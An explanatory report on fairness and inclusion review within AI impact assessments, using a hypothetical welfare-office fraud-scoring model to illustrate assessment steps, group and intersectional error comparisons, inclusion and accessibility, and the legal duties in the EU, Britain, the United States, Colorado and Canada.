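# Fairness and inclusion review in AI impact assessments

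## What an AI impact assessment is, and what fairness and inclusion review adds

An AI impact assessment is a structured, written review of how an AI system is likely to affect people. An organisation begins it before using the system. Many authors call it an algorithmic impact assessment. It typically covers systems that help officials or companies decide who gets a loan, a welfare payment or parole.

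A fairness review is one part of the assessment, in which reviewers check whether the system's errors, burdens and benefits fall unequally on different groups. In an inclusion review, they check whether affected people had a say in the system and whether everyone who needs it can use it.

An impact assessment differs from most other kinds of scrutiny in when it happens. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) takes its definition from the International Association for Impact Assessment, which places the review "while there is still an opportunity to modify" a proposal or to abandon it. That opportunity has mostly gone once an organisation has signed the contract and trained its staff.

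### The usual steps

Suppose a city welfare office receives 20,000 applications for income support a year and has enough staff to check 2,000 closely. It wants to buy a model that scores each application for the likelihood of error or fraud and puts the highest-scoring ones at the top of the caseworkers' list. Stahl and colleagues gathered 181 documents, found 38 usable assessment methods among them, and drew from these a generic sequence of steps that the office could follow to assess the model.

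The plan to buy the model triggers the assessment. The office names someone responsible for the model and someone responsible for the assessment. The assessment's owner writes down what the model is for, how it works and what the office hopes to gain, then considers whether it will affect people outside the office. If the model only sorted an internal filing queue, the assessment could stop there. But this model picks people for investigation, so the owner lists the groups it will affect (applicants, their children, caseworkers, welfare advisers) and finds representatives who can legitimately speak for them during the rest of the assessment.

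The reviewers and those representatives list what could go wrong and choose a measure for each problem, such as the share of honest applicants whom the model sends for checking, or the number of days a check adds before the first payment. The reviewers collect the data, keep a log, and decide what to change. The office publishes as much of this as it can and sets conditions for reopening the assessment, such as a new law or a run of unexpected complaints. These conditions apply until the office retires the model.

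Stahl and colleagues do not treat the order as strict, and they found the 38 methods still some way from agreeing on content and structure. A voluntary international standard, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers much of the same material and adds a formal approval step. It also covers unintended uses and foreseeable misuse. In the welfare office, one foreseeable misuse is a caseworker treating a high score as proof of fraud. ISO recommends assessing a system throughout its life, from design to monitoring after release.

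### From environmental law to public agencies

AI impact assessments are modelled on environmental ones. NEPA, a 1970 United States law, requires federal agencies to study how a proposed action would affect the human environment and to report the result in an environmental impact statement. In 2017 the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed something similar for predictive policing. A year later the AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, published a full scheme for public agencies in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018). Each agency would disclose a system before acquiring it, assess it, invite public comment, and give outside researchers access once it was running. Members of the public could challenge a poor assessment before an oversight body or in court. The agency would repeat the process on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years.

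Reisman and colleagues conceded that environmental statements, their precedent, have not solved environmental degradation, though observers credit the statements with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values. They also warned that, without oversight, agencies could complete the assessment as a formality and then forget it. They proposed the right of challenge partly for that reason.

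Their advice on scope is still sound. They define a system as more than its software, so an assessment of a court's risk score also covers the judges who read it. They also want a system assessed no matter how it was acquired. For example, the data-analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council. After press reports, the mayor's office let the contract expire. The data protection impact assessment in EU law overlaps with their proposal, but organisations do not have to publish it, and it does not provide for review by outside researchers. Canada's federal government later adopted parts of the proposal as a questionnaire.

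### Who assesses, and who can demand answers

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) compares five older kinds of assessment: fiscal, environmental, human rights, data protection and privacy. It identifies ten components that all five share, each of which can fail in its own ways.

| Component | What it settles | A common way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | The law or accepted norm behind the assessment | Wording so vague that companies regulate themselves |
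| Actor and forum | Who must explain the system, and to whom | One organisation plays both parts |
| Catalysing event | What triggers an assessment | Broad exemptions |
| Time frame | When the assessment takes place | Too early to know the design, or too late to change it |
| Public access | Who can read the results | Secrecy, or language only specialists follow |
| Public consultation | Who gives evidence, and how | Hearings that change nothing |
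| Method | How assessors foresee effects | A closed checklist for developers |
| Assessors | Who does the work | No access to the design, or dependence on the client |
| Impacts | What assessors measure | Measures that leave some harms out |
| Harms and redress | What people suffer, and what they can do about it | No channel for reporting a harm the assessors missed |

The pairing of actor and forum comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. When Anadarko Petroleum wanted to drill gas wells on federal land in Wyoming in 2014, the company was the actor and the federal Bureau of Land Management was the forum. Anadarko itself hired and paid the consultancy that did the assessment, which is a weakness, but the bureau could refuse the permit.

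The welfare office may have nothing like that. If its director commissions the assessment, reads it and decides what to do about it, the actor and the forum are the same, and Data & Society would not call the arrangement accountability, however honest the work. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues also argue that the process cannot reduce the harm without a body that can order changes. They wrote at the same institute, so the two sources amount to one argument, which rests on comparison with other fields rather than a test of AI assessments. An internal review can still catch a fault that the office is willing to fix, but anyone judging an assessment should be able to name the body that could have refused approval.

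That body also needs to inspect the system's inner workings, and *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) treats this access as a basic condition. Vendors often resist, citing trade secrecy. Reisman and colleagues propose that the purchase contract require vendors to waive secrecy claims over testing, validation and unequal effects.

Redress concerns the person affected. An applicant whose payment has stopped because of a bad score needs someone to appeal to and a way to get the money back. The office also needs to hear about harms it did not predict. Environmental law has an advantage because people can go to court over an inadequate assessment. Stahl and colleagues found little mention of outside sanctions in the AI assessment methods they studied.

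### Impacts and harms

Impact assessments distinguish impacts, which reviewers measure, from the harms people suffer. In Data & Society's example of a hiring program, the impact is unequal error rates for men and women, and the harm is unfair exclusion from the job. In an older case described by Metcalf and colleagues, environmental assessors estimate how much a project would raise pollutant levels in a water source, but they do not measure the illness or inedible crops that follow. Connecting the pollution to these harms takes a chemist who knows how the toxin moves through groundwater, a clinician who knows what it does to the body, and perhaps a psychologist who knows how exposure affects children's learning.

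Reviewers need such stand-ins because engineers, managers and regulators must have a common figure to discuss. But a figure chosen because the organisation already has it can miss the harm. Suppose the welfare office finds that its model wrongly sends 8% of honest lone parents for checking, and 8% of other honest applicants. The assessment records no difference. Yet each check delays payment by four weeks, and a lone parent without savings misses the rent, while an applicant with savings can wait. Counting weeks without income, or new rent arrears, would measure the harm more directly, though those figures cost more to collect.

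A system can also cause harm when it does exactly what its designers intended, a problem Data & Society calls the specification dilemma. Facial recognition can lead to a wrongful arrest if it confuses two faces, but even an accurate system can frighten people away from a demonstration, and accuracy tests won't detect that harm. Similarly, the welfare model might correctly find every small overpayment, and the office might then reclaim each one in full from people who had made an honest mistake.

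The human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned on Myanmar in 2018 shows how much an assessment's findings can differ from the harm people suffer. More than half a million Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh, but according to Data & Society, the word "refugee" does not appear in the report. The consultants interviewed about 60 people in Myanmar, including people whose rights Facebook might have affected, and reported effects on security, privacy, standard of living and other rights. No outside body had the power to demand a fuller account.

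### Assessment and audit

An audit is narrower than an impact assessment. Auditors compare a system's performance with a benchmark, such as an accuracy figure in a contract or a limit in law, and judge whether the difference is acceptable. Assessors often have to work out what the benchmark should be, and whether the organisation should have the system at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists assessment, documentation, audit and redress as separate instruments.

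Data & Society sorts auditors by their distance from the developer. First-party auditors work inside the developer's organisation. Second-party auditors come from outside at the developer's invitation and can see the system's internals, while third-party auditors have no such access and must judge from the outputs. The Gender Shades project, led by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, was a third-party audit. It ran a purpose-built set of faces through several companies' facial recognition services and compared accuracy by race and gender. Third-party auditors usually cannot do such work until a system has launched.

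An audit can supply good evidence for an impact assessment, but it does not replace one. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a scoring tool to help screen calls about child welfare. Several teams have examined the tool, including internal auditors, outside fairness and ethics reviewers, and a hostile social scientist, and their results conflicted. Data & Society argues that only a forum with recognised authority can turn such findings into a basis for action.

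### Fairness, and the groups to compare

A fairness review compares groups, starting with those defined by protected characteristics, which are attributes on which the law restricts unequal treatment. These characteristics vary between laws. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lists race, sex, language, religion, national or social origin and property, among others, and its list is open-ended. Australian federal law adds age, disability and sexual orientation. Language and property are easy to overlook but may matter most in a welfare office.

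Deleting these attributes from the data does not rule out unequal treatment, because the remaining data may contain proxies, which are unprotected variables correlated with protected ones. If the office removes nationality but keeps postcode, number of past addresses and years of work in the country, the model can still treat recent migrants differently. The reviewers would also no longer have the nationality data they need to check for this.

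Comparing people by one characteristic at a time can also hide what happens to an intersectional group, meaning people who share two or more characteristics. For example, the model might assess 400 honest applicants, with 100 each of migrant women, migrant men, locally born women and locally born men. If it wrongly picks out 20 migrant women, 20 locally born men and 10 people in each of the other two groups, the error rate is 15% for women, men, migrants and the locally born. Only a comparison of all four groups shows that the model wrongly picks out migrant women twice as often as migrant men.

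### Diversity and inclusion

None of these comparisons shows who had a say in the system. Zowghi and da Rimini (2023), in *Diversity and Inclusion in Artificial Intelligence*, define diversity as the representation of differences in people's attributes within a group or society. They define inclusion as the process of "proactively involving and representing the most relevant humans with diverse attributes", meaning both the people the system affects and the people who affect it. They leave AI fairness aside as a separate and well-documented topic.

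By these definitions, the welfare office could have a diverse project team but no inclusion if no applicant ever saw the plans. Zowghi and da Rimini warn against expecting diverse team members to stand in for affected groups, whose members differ in their views and experience.

They divide an AI system and its surroundings into five pillars. The first is humans, meaning the applicants and caseworkers the model affects and the engineers who build it. The second is data, which for the welfare office would mean old investigation files, with too many cases from the districts inspectors preferred to visit. Process runs from the first idea to monitoring after launch, and an applicant who joins only at the end cannot question whether the office should score people at all. The system pillar is the software, tested in its real setting. Governance covers the rules and bodies in charge, and inclusion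 here might mean giving a claimants' group a seat on the board that approves changes. Later papers have taken up the scheme. *A Question Bank to Assess AI Inclusivity* (2025) builds on the definition, and *Diversity and Inclusion in AI* (2025) is a survey of practitioners organised around the pillars.

The definition is mainly about involvement and representation. An inclusion review also has to cover access, where the two reviews can most easily give opposite answers. Suppose the welfare model wrongly picks out the same share of every group, including intersectional groups. Each person it picks gets a letter, in one language, with ten days to upload documents to a website that does not work with a screen reader. Blind applicants and people who struggle to read miss the deadline, and the office closes their cases. The model still passes the fairness test, which checks only its scores. The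 test also misses people who gave up on the online application form, because they are not in the data.

Now suppose the office instead designs the letters with claimants, translates them, accepts documents by post or at the counter, and gives a claimants' group a vote on the project. But the model, which the vendor trained on the old investigation files, wrongly picks out migrants at twice the rate of other applicants. The claimants on the board know only their own cases and those of their friends, so they could not have noticed this without a count across all the applications.

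## Which systems must be reviewed by law

Whether the welfare office has to make that count depends mainly on where it is. Britain already requires such an office to look into unequal effects before using the model. The EU will require it to assess the model's effect on people's fundamental rights, but only from December 2027. In the United States, no federal law requires a city to assess such a model, although people harmed by the model may have a claim under civil rights law.

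An organisation can work out whether the law requires it to review a system from four facts: where the affected people are, whether the organisation is a public body or does a public body's work, what decision the system feeds into, and when the system goes into use.

### Who must assess under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Most of these are listed in Annex III, which covers uses in areas including education, employment, welfare, credit, policing, migration and the courts. Article 27 requires certain deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use an AI system, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The Act calls developers "providers".

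According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for every Annex III system except those in critical infrastructure. The law firm Freshfields describes the excepted systems as safety components in services such as road traffic, water and electricity. Other deployers must carry out a FRIA only for systems that judge people's creditworthiness or price life or health insurance.

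It isn't always obvious which private companies provide public services. The Act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Recital 96*, links these services to tasks in the public interest in education, healthcare, social services, housing and the administration of justice. A company that runs a clinic or manages social housing may therefore be covered. An ordinary private employer that screens job applications with AI uses a high-risk system but doesn't have to carry out a FRIA. Even a bank that must assess its credit model doesn't have to assess its hiring model.

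A provider can also conclude that a system on the list is not high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task. The provider must write down its reasons before selling the system, and a deployer should ask to see them. In July 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on this classification, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The welfare model almost certainly does not qualify for this exception, because it scores individual people and the exception does not cover systems that profile people.

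### What the assessment must contain

Under Article 27, the deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, and how people will oversee it. The deployer must also identify the groups the system is likely to affect "in the specific context", and use information from the provider to identify the specific harms each group risks. It must then set out what it will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain.

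Because of the words about context, the welfare office would have to list lone parents, recent migrants and blind applicants in its own city as affected groups, and say that a wrong check could leave them without income for four weeks. An entry such as "vulnerable persons" would not be specific enough.

Yet Article 27 does not require error rates by group or oblige the deployer to consult anyone. A deployer could satisfy the wording by listing the affected groups and writing a paragraph on the risks to each. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. This criticism seems fair. In the terms used in this report, Article 27 requires the beginnings of a fairness review and very little inclusion review.

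The duty applies to the first use of a system, and the deployer must update the assessment when any part of it goes out of date. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. This saves work but is risky for fairness. For example, a vendor's assessment from a city with few migrants provides no useful information about error rates among migrants elsewhere.

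The deployer sends the completed form to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. Article 27 requires the deployer to notify the authority but not to get its approval. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the official amendments, includes a revised Article 77 that lets national bodies that enforce non-discrimination law obtain such documents through the regulator.

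### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The FRIA duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's formal title, explains that technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the Act were behind schedule, and that compliance was more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus also sets a later date, 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but this does not affect FRIAs.

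If an organisation puts a high-risk system into service before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that launches a credit model in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without doing a FRIA. Public authorities, however, must make their older high-risk systems comply by 2 August 2030, even if the designs have not changed.

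The official form is still a draft. On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft questionnaire and an explanatory notice. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, it invites comments until 15 January 2027 and says that deployers will have to use the final version. An office that starts now can follow the draft, but will probably have to transfer its answers to the final version.

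### Data protection assessments and the expert note

During the delay, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still requires a data protection impact assessment when an organisation plans to process personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. If the welfare office launched its model in March 2027, it would need this assessment straight away and a FRIA later.

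The two assessments overlap, and the Omnibus makes them easier to combine. A deployer may now refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment in the FRIA, or copy them into it. It must still add whatever is missing. According to Freshfields, the rights that a data protection assessment tends to leave out include access to justice and the right to good administration.

Alessandro Mantelero, an outside expert, makes the same point at greater length in a May 2026 note, which he wrote for the European Commission's research department to help applicants for EU research money. Mantelero (2026) states in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* that the note is not official EU guidance and creates no obligations. According to the trade journalist Luis Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, Mantelero argues that assessors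 who start from data protection end up justifying their decisions in those terms and give other rights limited attention.

Its remedy is to rate the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, how severe it would be and how hard it would be to undo. The note gives no numerical scores and does not average across rights. Averaging would be a mistake because it could hide a serious risk to one right. If the welfare office scored ten rights from 1 to 4, and gave nine of them a 1 and non-discrimination a 4, the average would be 1.3, which looks like a low risk.

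The note gives sensible advice on method but is not a reliable source for dates, because it cites only the 2024 version of the Act and does not mention the Omnibus.

Another change in the Omnibus removes an obstacle to fairness review. EU law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex, age or nationality. A new Article 4a lets deployers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be adequate. They must limit access to the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards. The article does not require deployers to check for bias.

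### Britain's equality duty

British public bodies have had a broader duty for much longer. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010 requires a public authority, in everything it does, to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. This public sector equality duty also binds private organisations when they carry out public functions. It has no list of high-risk systems and no exemption for pilots. The most important AI case on the duty concerned a pilot.

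Between May 2017 and April 2019, South Wales Police used live facial recognition about 50 times at public events. The system, AFR Locate, compared faces from a camera feed with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If it found a match, it alerted an officer, who looked at the two images and decided whether to act. It deleted faces that didn't match. The police may have scanned around 500,000 faces, nearly all of them belonging to people who weren't on a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner from Cardiff, was probably one of these people. He had been near the cameras on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a defence exhibition in March 2018.

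Bridges sued, arguing among other things that the police had never properly considered whether the software made more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities. The police had written an equality impact assessment in April 2017, headed "Initial Assessment", and never wrote another. An expert witness, Anil Jain, said that the accuracy of such systems could depend on the faces used to train them, and that the police could hardly confirm whether their software was biased without knowing what was in the training dataset.

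The lower court dismissed the claim in 2019. It saw "an air of unreality" in the equality argument, because nobody had shown that this software was biased and an officer checked every match. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020), three Court of Appeal judges unanimously disagreed. They held that the police had breached the duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software had a racial or sexual bias. The Law Gazette reported that the breach covered both dates and was continuing. The judges also said there was no clear evidence that the software was biased.

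The case is useful to reviewers because the police were at fault for not checking whether the system might discriminate. Bridges did not have to prove that it did, and he did not allege it in the Court of Appeal. The judges also found the police's data protection assessment deficient, because it assumed that the scheme did not infringe privacy rights when, they held, it did. Bridges lost on proportionality, since the judges thought the effect on his own privacy minor and proportionate to the benefits. They granted a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully on the points he won.

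The judges relied on principles from an earlier case, *Bracking* (2013). A public body must consider equality both before adopting a policy and while applying it. It must do this with rigour and an open mind, obtain any relevant information it lacks, and not delegate the duty. In *Bridges*, the manufacturer had declined to reveal details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found this understandable but held that it did not release the police from their own duty. They also did not accept the officer's check as sufficient, because people make mistakes in identifying faces too.

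The welfare office therefore cannot defend itself by saying that the vendor withheld information. It could make disclosure a condition of the contract, run its own test on past cases, or buy a different system. It should also keep a dated record. English law does not require a written equality impact assessment (the Welsh and Scottish rules are more specific), but an office without one will struggle to show what it considered.

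The section 149 duty governs how a body makes a decision but does not require a particular outcome. If the office tests the model properly, finds a gap between groups and goes ahead for stated reasons, it may well have complied. It could still lose a separate claim that the model discriminates.

### The United States

American civil rights law recognises both deliberate discrimination and disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. An algorithm can easily do this without anyone intending it, so much of the legal case for fairness review in the United States is based on disparate impact.

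The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement since 2025. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing agencies to stop prioritising it. That December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes.

Fourteen states, including California, New York and Illinois, have replied. The State Attorneys General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued in September 2026, maintains that civil rights law still covers both intent and effect, and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite laws that Congress passed. This argument is right about employment, where Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991 and rejected applicants can still sue. It is weaker for Title VI, where the effects test rested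 largely on agency regulations that the government is now repealing. The guidance covers policies and practices in general. It recommends data collection and public engagement as ways to check for unfairness, but creates no new duties.

Federal agencies must assess some of their own AI. A memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21 of April 2025, applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and write an impact assessment that covers the quality of the data and the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive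 a requirement. The memorandum replaced a 2024 version that told agencies to look specifically for algorithmic discrimination and to consult affected communities. The new version doesn't spell out either step, but a federal reviewer can still do both as part of assessing effects on civil rights. The memorandum does not bind cities, states or private companies.

Colorado came closest to requiring private companies to review their AI systems for fairness. Its 2024 AI Act would have made users of high-risk systems run a risk-management programme, carry out impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The act was due to start on 30 June 2026 but never took effect, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.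 *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*, by the law firm Constangy, describes the remaining requirements as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

Colorado's new law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). A company that had prepared for the old act should still keep its fairness tests, because general discrimination law continues to apply to these decisions. Local rules can add further requirements. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of some hiring tools.

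### Whether the law should require these reviews

The simpler of the two main arguments against mandatory review is about cost. Critics said Colorado's first act was too broad, burdensome for businesses and uncertain, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the act's repeal to complaints from industry and the federal government. The EU heard similar complaints but postponed the FRIA instead of repealing it. The EU blamed the delay on late standards and unprepared regulators, which is a reason to wait until people know what the rules mean but doesn't show that the reviews are poor value.

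Sirpa Rautio, the director of the EU's rights agency, FRA, takes the opposite view, that assessing these risks is "good practice and good for business" because it builds trust and legal certainty, but this is also an assertion. It is more useful to weigh the cost of a review against what the system can do to people. A week of testing is a small burden for a model that can stop the income of 2,000 households a year, but it would be a waste for one that sorts an internal filing queue. A law that required it for both would deserve the complaint.

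The other argument is that fairness reviews push organisations into treating people unequally. Executive Order 14281 claims that disparate-impact liability all but forces employers to consider race and balance their results by race to avoid being sued. This does happen. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam, and no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion. Fearing a disparate-impact claim, the city threw out the results. White and Hispanic candidates with high scores sued, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) the Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that the city had discriminated by race without a strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case.

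The attorneys general answer that the law forbids only unjustified effects. A fire service can keep a test that predicts good firefighting, even if groups score differently, unless a less harmful test would work as well. They add that looking at effects can expose deliberate but disguised discrimination. Brown (2026) reports in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* that civil rights advocates worry federal policy will stop states from acting on this view.

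The strength of the critics' objection depends on what an organisation does after finding a gap. Suppose the welfare model wrongly picks out 20% of honest migrants and 10% of other honest applicants, and the number of past addresses causes the difference. The office could drop that variable for everybody, or it could keep it and require a higher score before checking a migrant, so that two applicants with the same score are treated differently because of where they were born. The objection is strong against the higher threshold, much weaker against dropping the variable, and weaker still against measuring the gap, which changes nobody's treatment.

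*Ricci* supports early review. The Supreme Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance. New Haven lost because it acted after candidates had sat the exam, when city officials had already seen the results by race. Given the American dispute, it is sensible to take legal advice before adjusting scores by group, but the dispute is a poor reason to skip the review.

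### Duties in December 2026, and triggers for everyone else

| Duty | Who has it | What sets it off | What it demands | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU FRIA | Public bodies and private providers of public services; other deployers only for credit scoring and for life or health insurance | First use of an Annex III system, except critical infrastructure | Affected groups, specific harms, oversight, complaints | From 2 December 2027; older public-authority systems by 2 August 2030 |
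| EU data protection impact assessment | Any organisation under the GDPR | Processing likely to put rights at high risk | Risks to people's rights, and measures against them | In force |
| British equality duty | Public authorities, and others carrying out public functions | Any policy or system, including a pilot | Reasonable enquiries into unequal effects, before and during use | In force |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | High-impact AI | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring, appeals | Compliance deadline passed in April 2026 |
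| Colorado SB 26-189 | Organisations making consequential decisions about consumers | A tool that materially influences the decision | Notice, records, human review | From 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it |
| US disparate-impact law | Varies by statute and state | An unjustified unequal effect | No set form of review | In force in employment; federal enforcement in retreat |

Many organisations will not be covered by the rules in the table, or will have years before they must comply. They can set their own requirement to assess systems, and the international standard introduced earlier, ISO/IEC 42005, is written for this. It advises an organisation to decide in advance when it will assess a system and to set thresholds for sensitive uses and for uses it will restrict. An organisation cannot be certified against ISO/IEC 42005 because it is guidance, but it can be certified against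 ISO/IEC 42001, a related standard on managing AI that requires impact assessments.

*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which the European civil society centre ECNL wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, is free and has five phases. It is aimed mainly at public authorities, but any organisation can use it. Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire to decide how much scrutiny a system needs.

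The laws above also supply workable triggers. An organisation could begin a fairness and inclusion review whenever one of these is true:

- The system will materially influence a decision about someone's income, job, home, credit, education, healthcare or liberty. This borrows Colorado's wording and most of the EU's list, and drops the distinction between public and private bodies.
- Researchers have found bias in the same type of system, even if nobody has found it in this product. Facial recognition was in that position when South Wales Police began their trial.
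- The vendor will not say what data it used or how error rates differ between groups.
- The organisation wants to run a pilot on real cases.
- A system already in use gets a new model, a new purpose or a new group of people to judge.
- Complaints or appeals from one group begin to rise.

The organisation should settle these triggers before it considers a particular product, and someone other than the manager who wants to buy the product should decide whether a review is necessary. If that person decides it is not, they can record the reasons in a dated note in a few minutes. In 2020, South Wales Police had little more to show the judges than an initial form from April 2017.

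## Writing fairness and inclusion questions into the assessment form

Once a trigger applies, someone has to fill in an assessment form. Most organisations already have a general risk form that covers security, privacy and cost, and adding fairness and inclusion questions to it is usually easier than setting up a separate process. Canada's federal government has done this in public over several revisions, so other organisations can learn from its questionnaire and its mistakes.

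Canada has no general AI law, according to Chambers' legal guide *Doing Business In* (2026), but the federal government has regulated its own systems since 2019 through its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive covers systems, including simple rule-based software, that make administrative decisions about clients or help officials make them. The department must complete an assessment at the start of the design phase, repeat it before launch and publish the final results. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft revision from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, counts a system as already in live use if its test outputs affect real clients, so a trial can count as a launch.

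The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets management rules for other departments and also maintains the questionnaire. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce the risk, according to the Secretariat's web page *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026.

### What the Canadian questions cover

The current wording of the questions comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). Near the start, the department must say whether its programme serves "equity denied groups", a Canadian term for groups that face barriers to equal opportunity. If so, it must name them and explain how it will prevent harm to them. Any office that pays income support will tick "yes", so the tick alone is uninformative. The names matter more, and they need to be specific,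 as in the EU's assessment. "People on low incomes" would be too broad because it describes the welfare office's whole caseload.

The department must say whether anyone has assessed the system for barriers to disabled people, whether the system conforms to a national accessibility standard, and whether the department has tested how well it works for clients with a variety of disabilities, or explain why it hasn't run such a test. The welfare office could answer all of these questions correctly for its scoring model and still miss its inaccessible upload website, so a form should define the system as everything between the application and the payment.

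The department must say whether it has checked for variables that could act as proxies for a protected characteristic, what it found, and what it did in response. The welfare office would need to discuss postcode and number of past addresses.

Another question covers how well the system performs for people with "a range of personal and intersectional identity factors", such as gender, age, race, language and disability. If the department found differences, it must say whether they are justified and whether it has dealt with their later effects. The question doesn't specify which error rate to compare or how large a gap is acceptable, and the department decides what is justified. However, a later question requires the department to describe the metrics it used to look for bias.

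The data questions are better designed. The department must say whether the training and testing data represent its clients, and whether biases in the training data could lead to discrimination. It can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", but must explain each answer. If it reports no bias, it must describe how it confirmed this. Representative data can still mislead. The welfare office's old files might contain the right share of migrants, but if inspectors investigated migrants more thoroughly, they would have found more of the migrants' mistakes.

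The consultation questions start with a list of possible consultees, from legal services to Indigenous organisations, and the department must say at which stage it involved each one. It must also say whether it consulted the clients the system will affect most and, separately, those it will affect adversely. This distinction is useful because the two groups can differ. The welfare model would most affect the 2,000 households it sends for checking, but it could also harm people who give up on their applications because they have heard about the checks. A department that consulted neither group can still complete the form by explaining why.

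Departments must also consider two questions that are easy to overlook: what happens to people whom the system wrongly includes or leaves out, and whether anyone could be worse off because the system doesn't apply to them. For example, an automated route might pay people in two days while the manual route takes six weeks.

### What the 2023 and 2025 revisions added

Before the 2023 revision, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies of the Secretariat's staff reviewed the directive in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. They noted that it dealt with bias in data but not with bias arising from the model. A model can treat a small group badly even when the data about that group are accurate. If recent migrants are 3% of applicants, for example, a model trained to be right as often as possible may learn patterns that suit the other 97%. The reviewers recommended extending bias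 tests to the model, adding questions about why a department wants to automate, and publishing expert reviews before launch.

The Canadian government adopted the wider bias tests. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires many departments to complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus (GBA Plus) while developing or modifying a system. GBA Plus is the government's method for analysing how a policy or system affects people by gender and other characteristics, including combinations of them.

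The 2025 revision made larger changes to the questionnaire. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* web page listed 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, and the total has since grown from 85 to 106. The older form asked whether clients were "particularly vulnerable" and left the department to decide what that meant. It had no questions about proxies, intersectional groups, representative data or consultation with the people most affected. It asked whether the system would create barriers for disabled people, but a department could answer "no" without checking. Now the department must first say whether anyone has assessed this.

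The 2024 draft of the directive also proposed requiring departments to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and to use these records to correct problems. Before launch, departments would have to send the Secretariat a summary of how their use of the system is fair.

### What GBA Plus must contain

The amount of scrutiny depends on a system's impact level, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact). The directive requires a GBA Plus at every level except Level I, and the required contents are the same at Levels II, III and IV.

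Under the 2023 text, the analysis had to cover how the system, its data and the resulting decision affect people by gender or other identity factors, and what the department was doing about any risks. The 2024 draft is more specific, requiring the department to assess the effects on different population groups and cite data where possible. It recommends breaking the data down by gender and by other factors such as age, disability and race. If the department lacks these data, it must identify the gaps.

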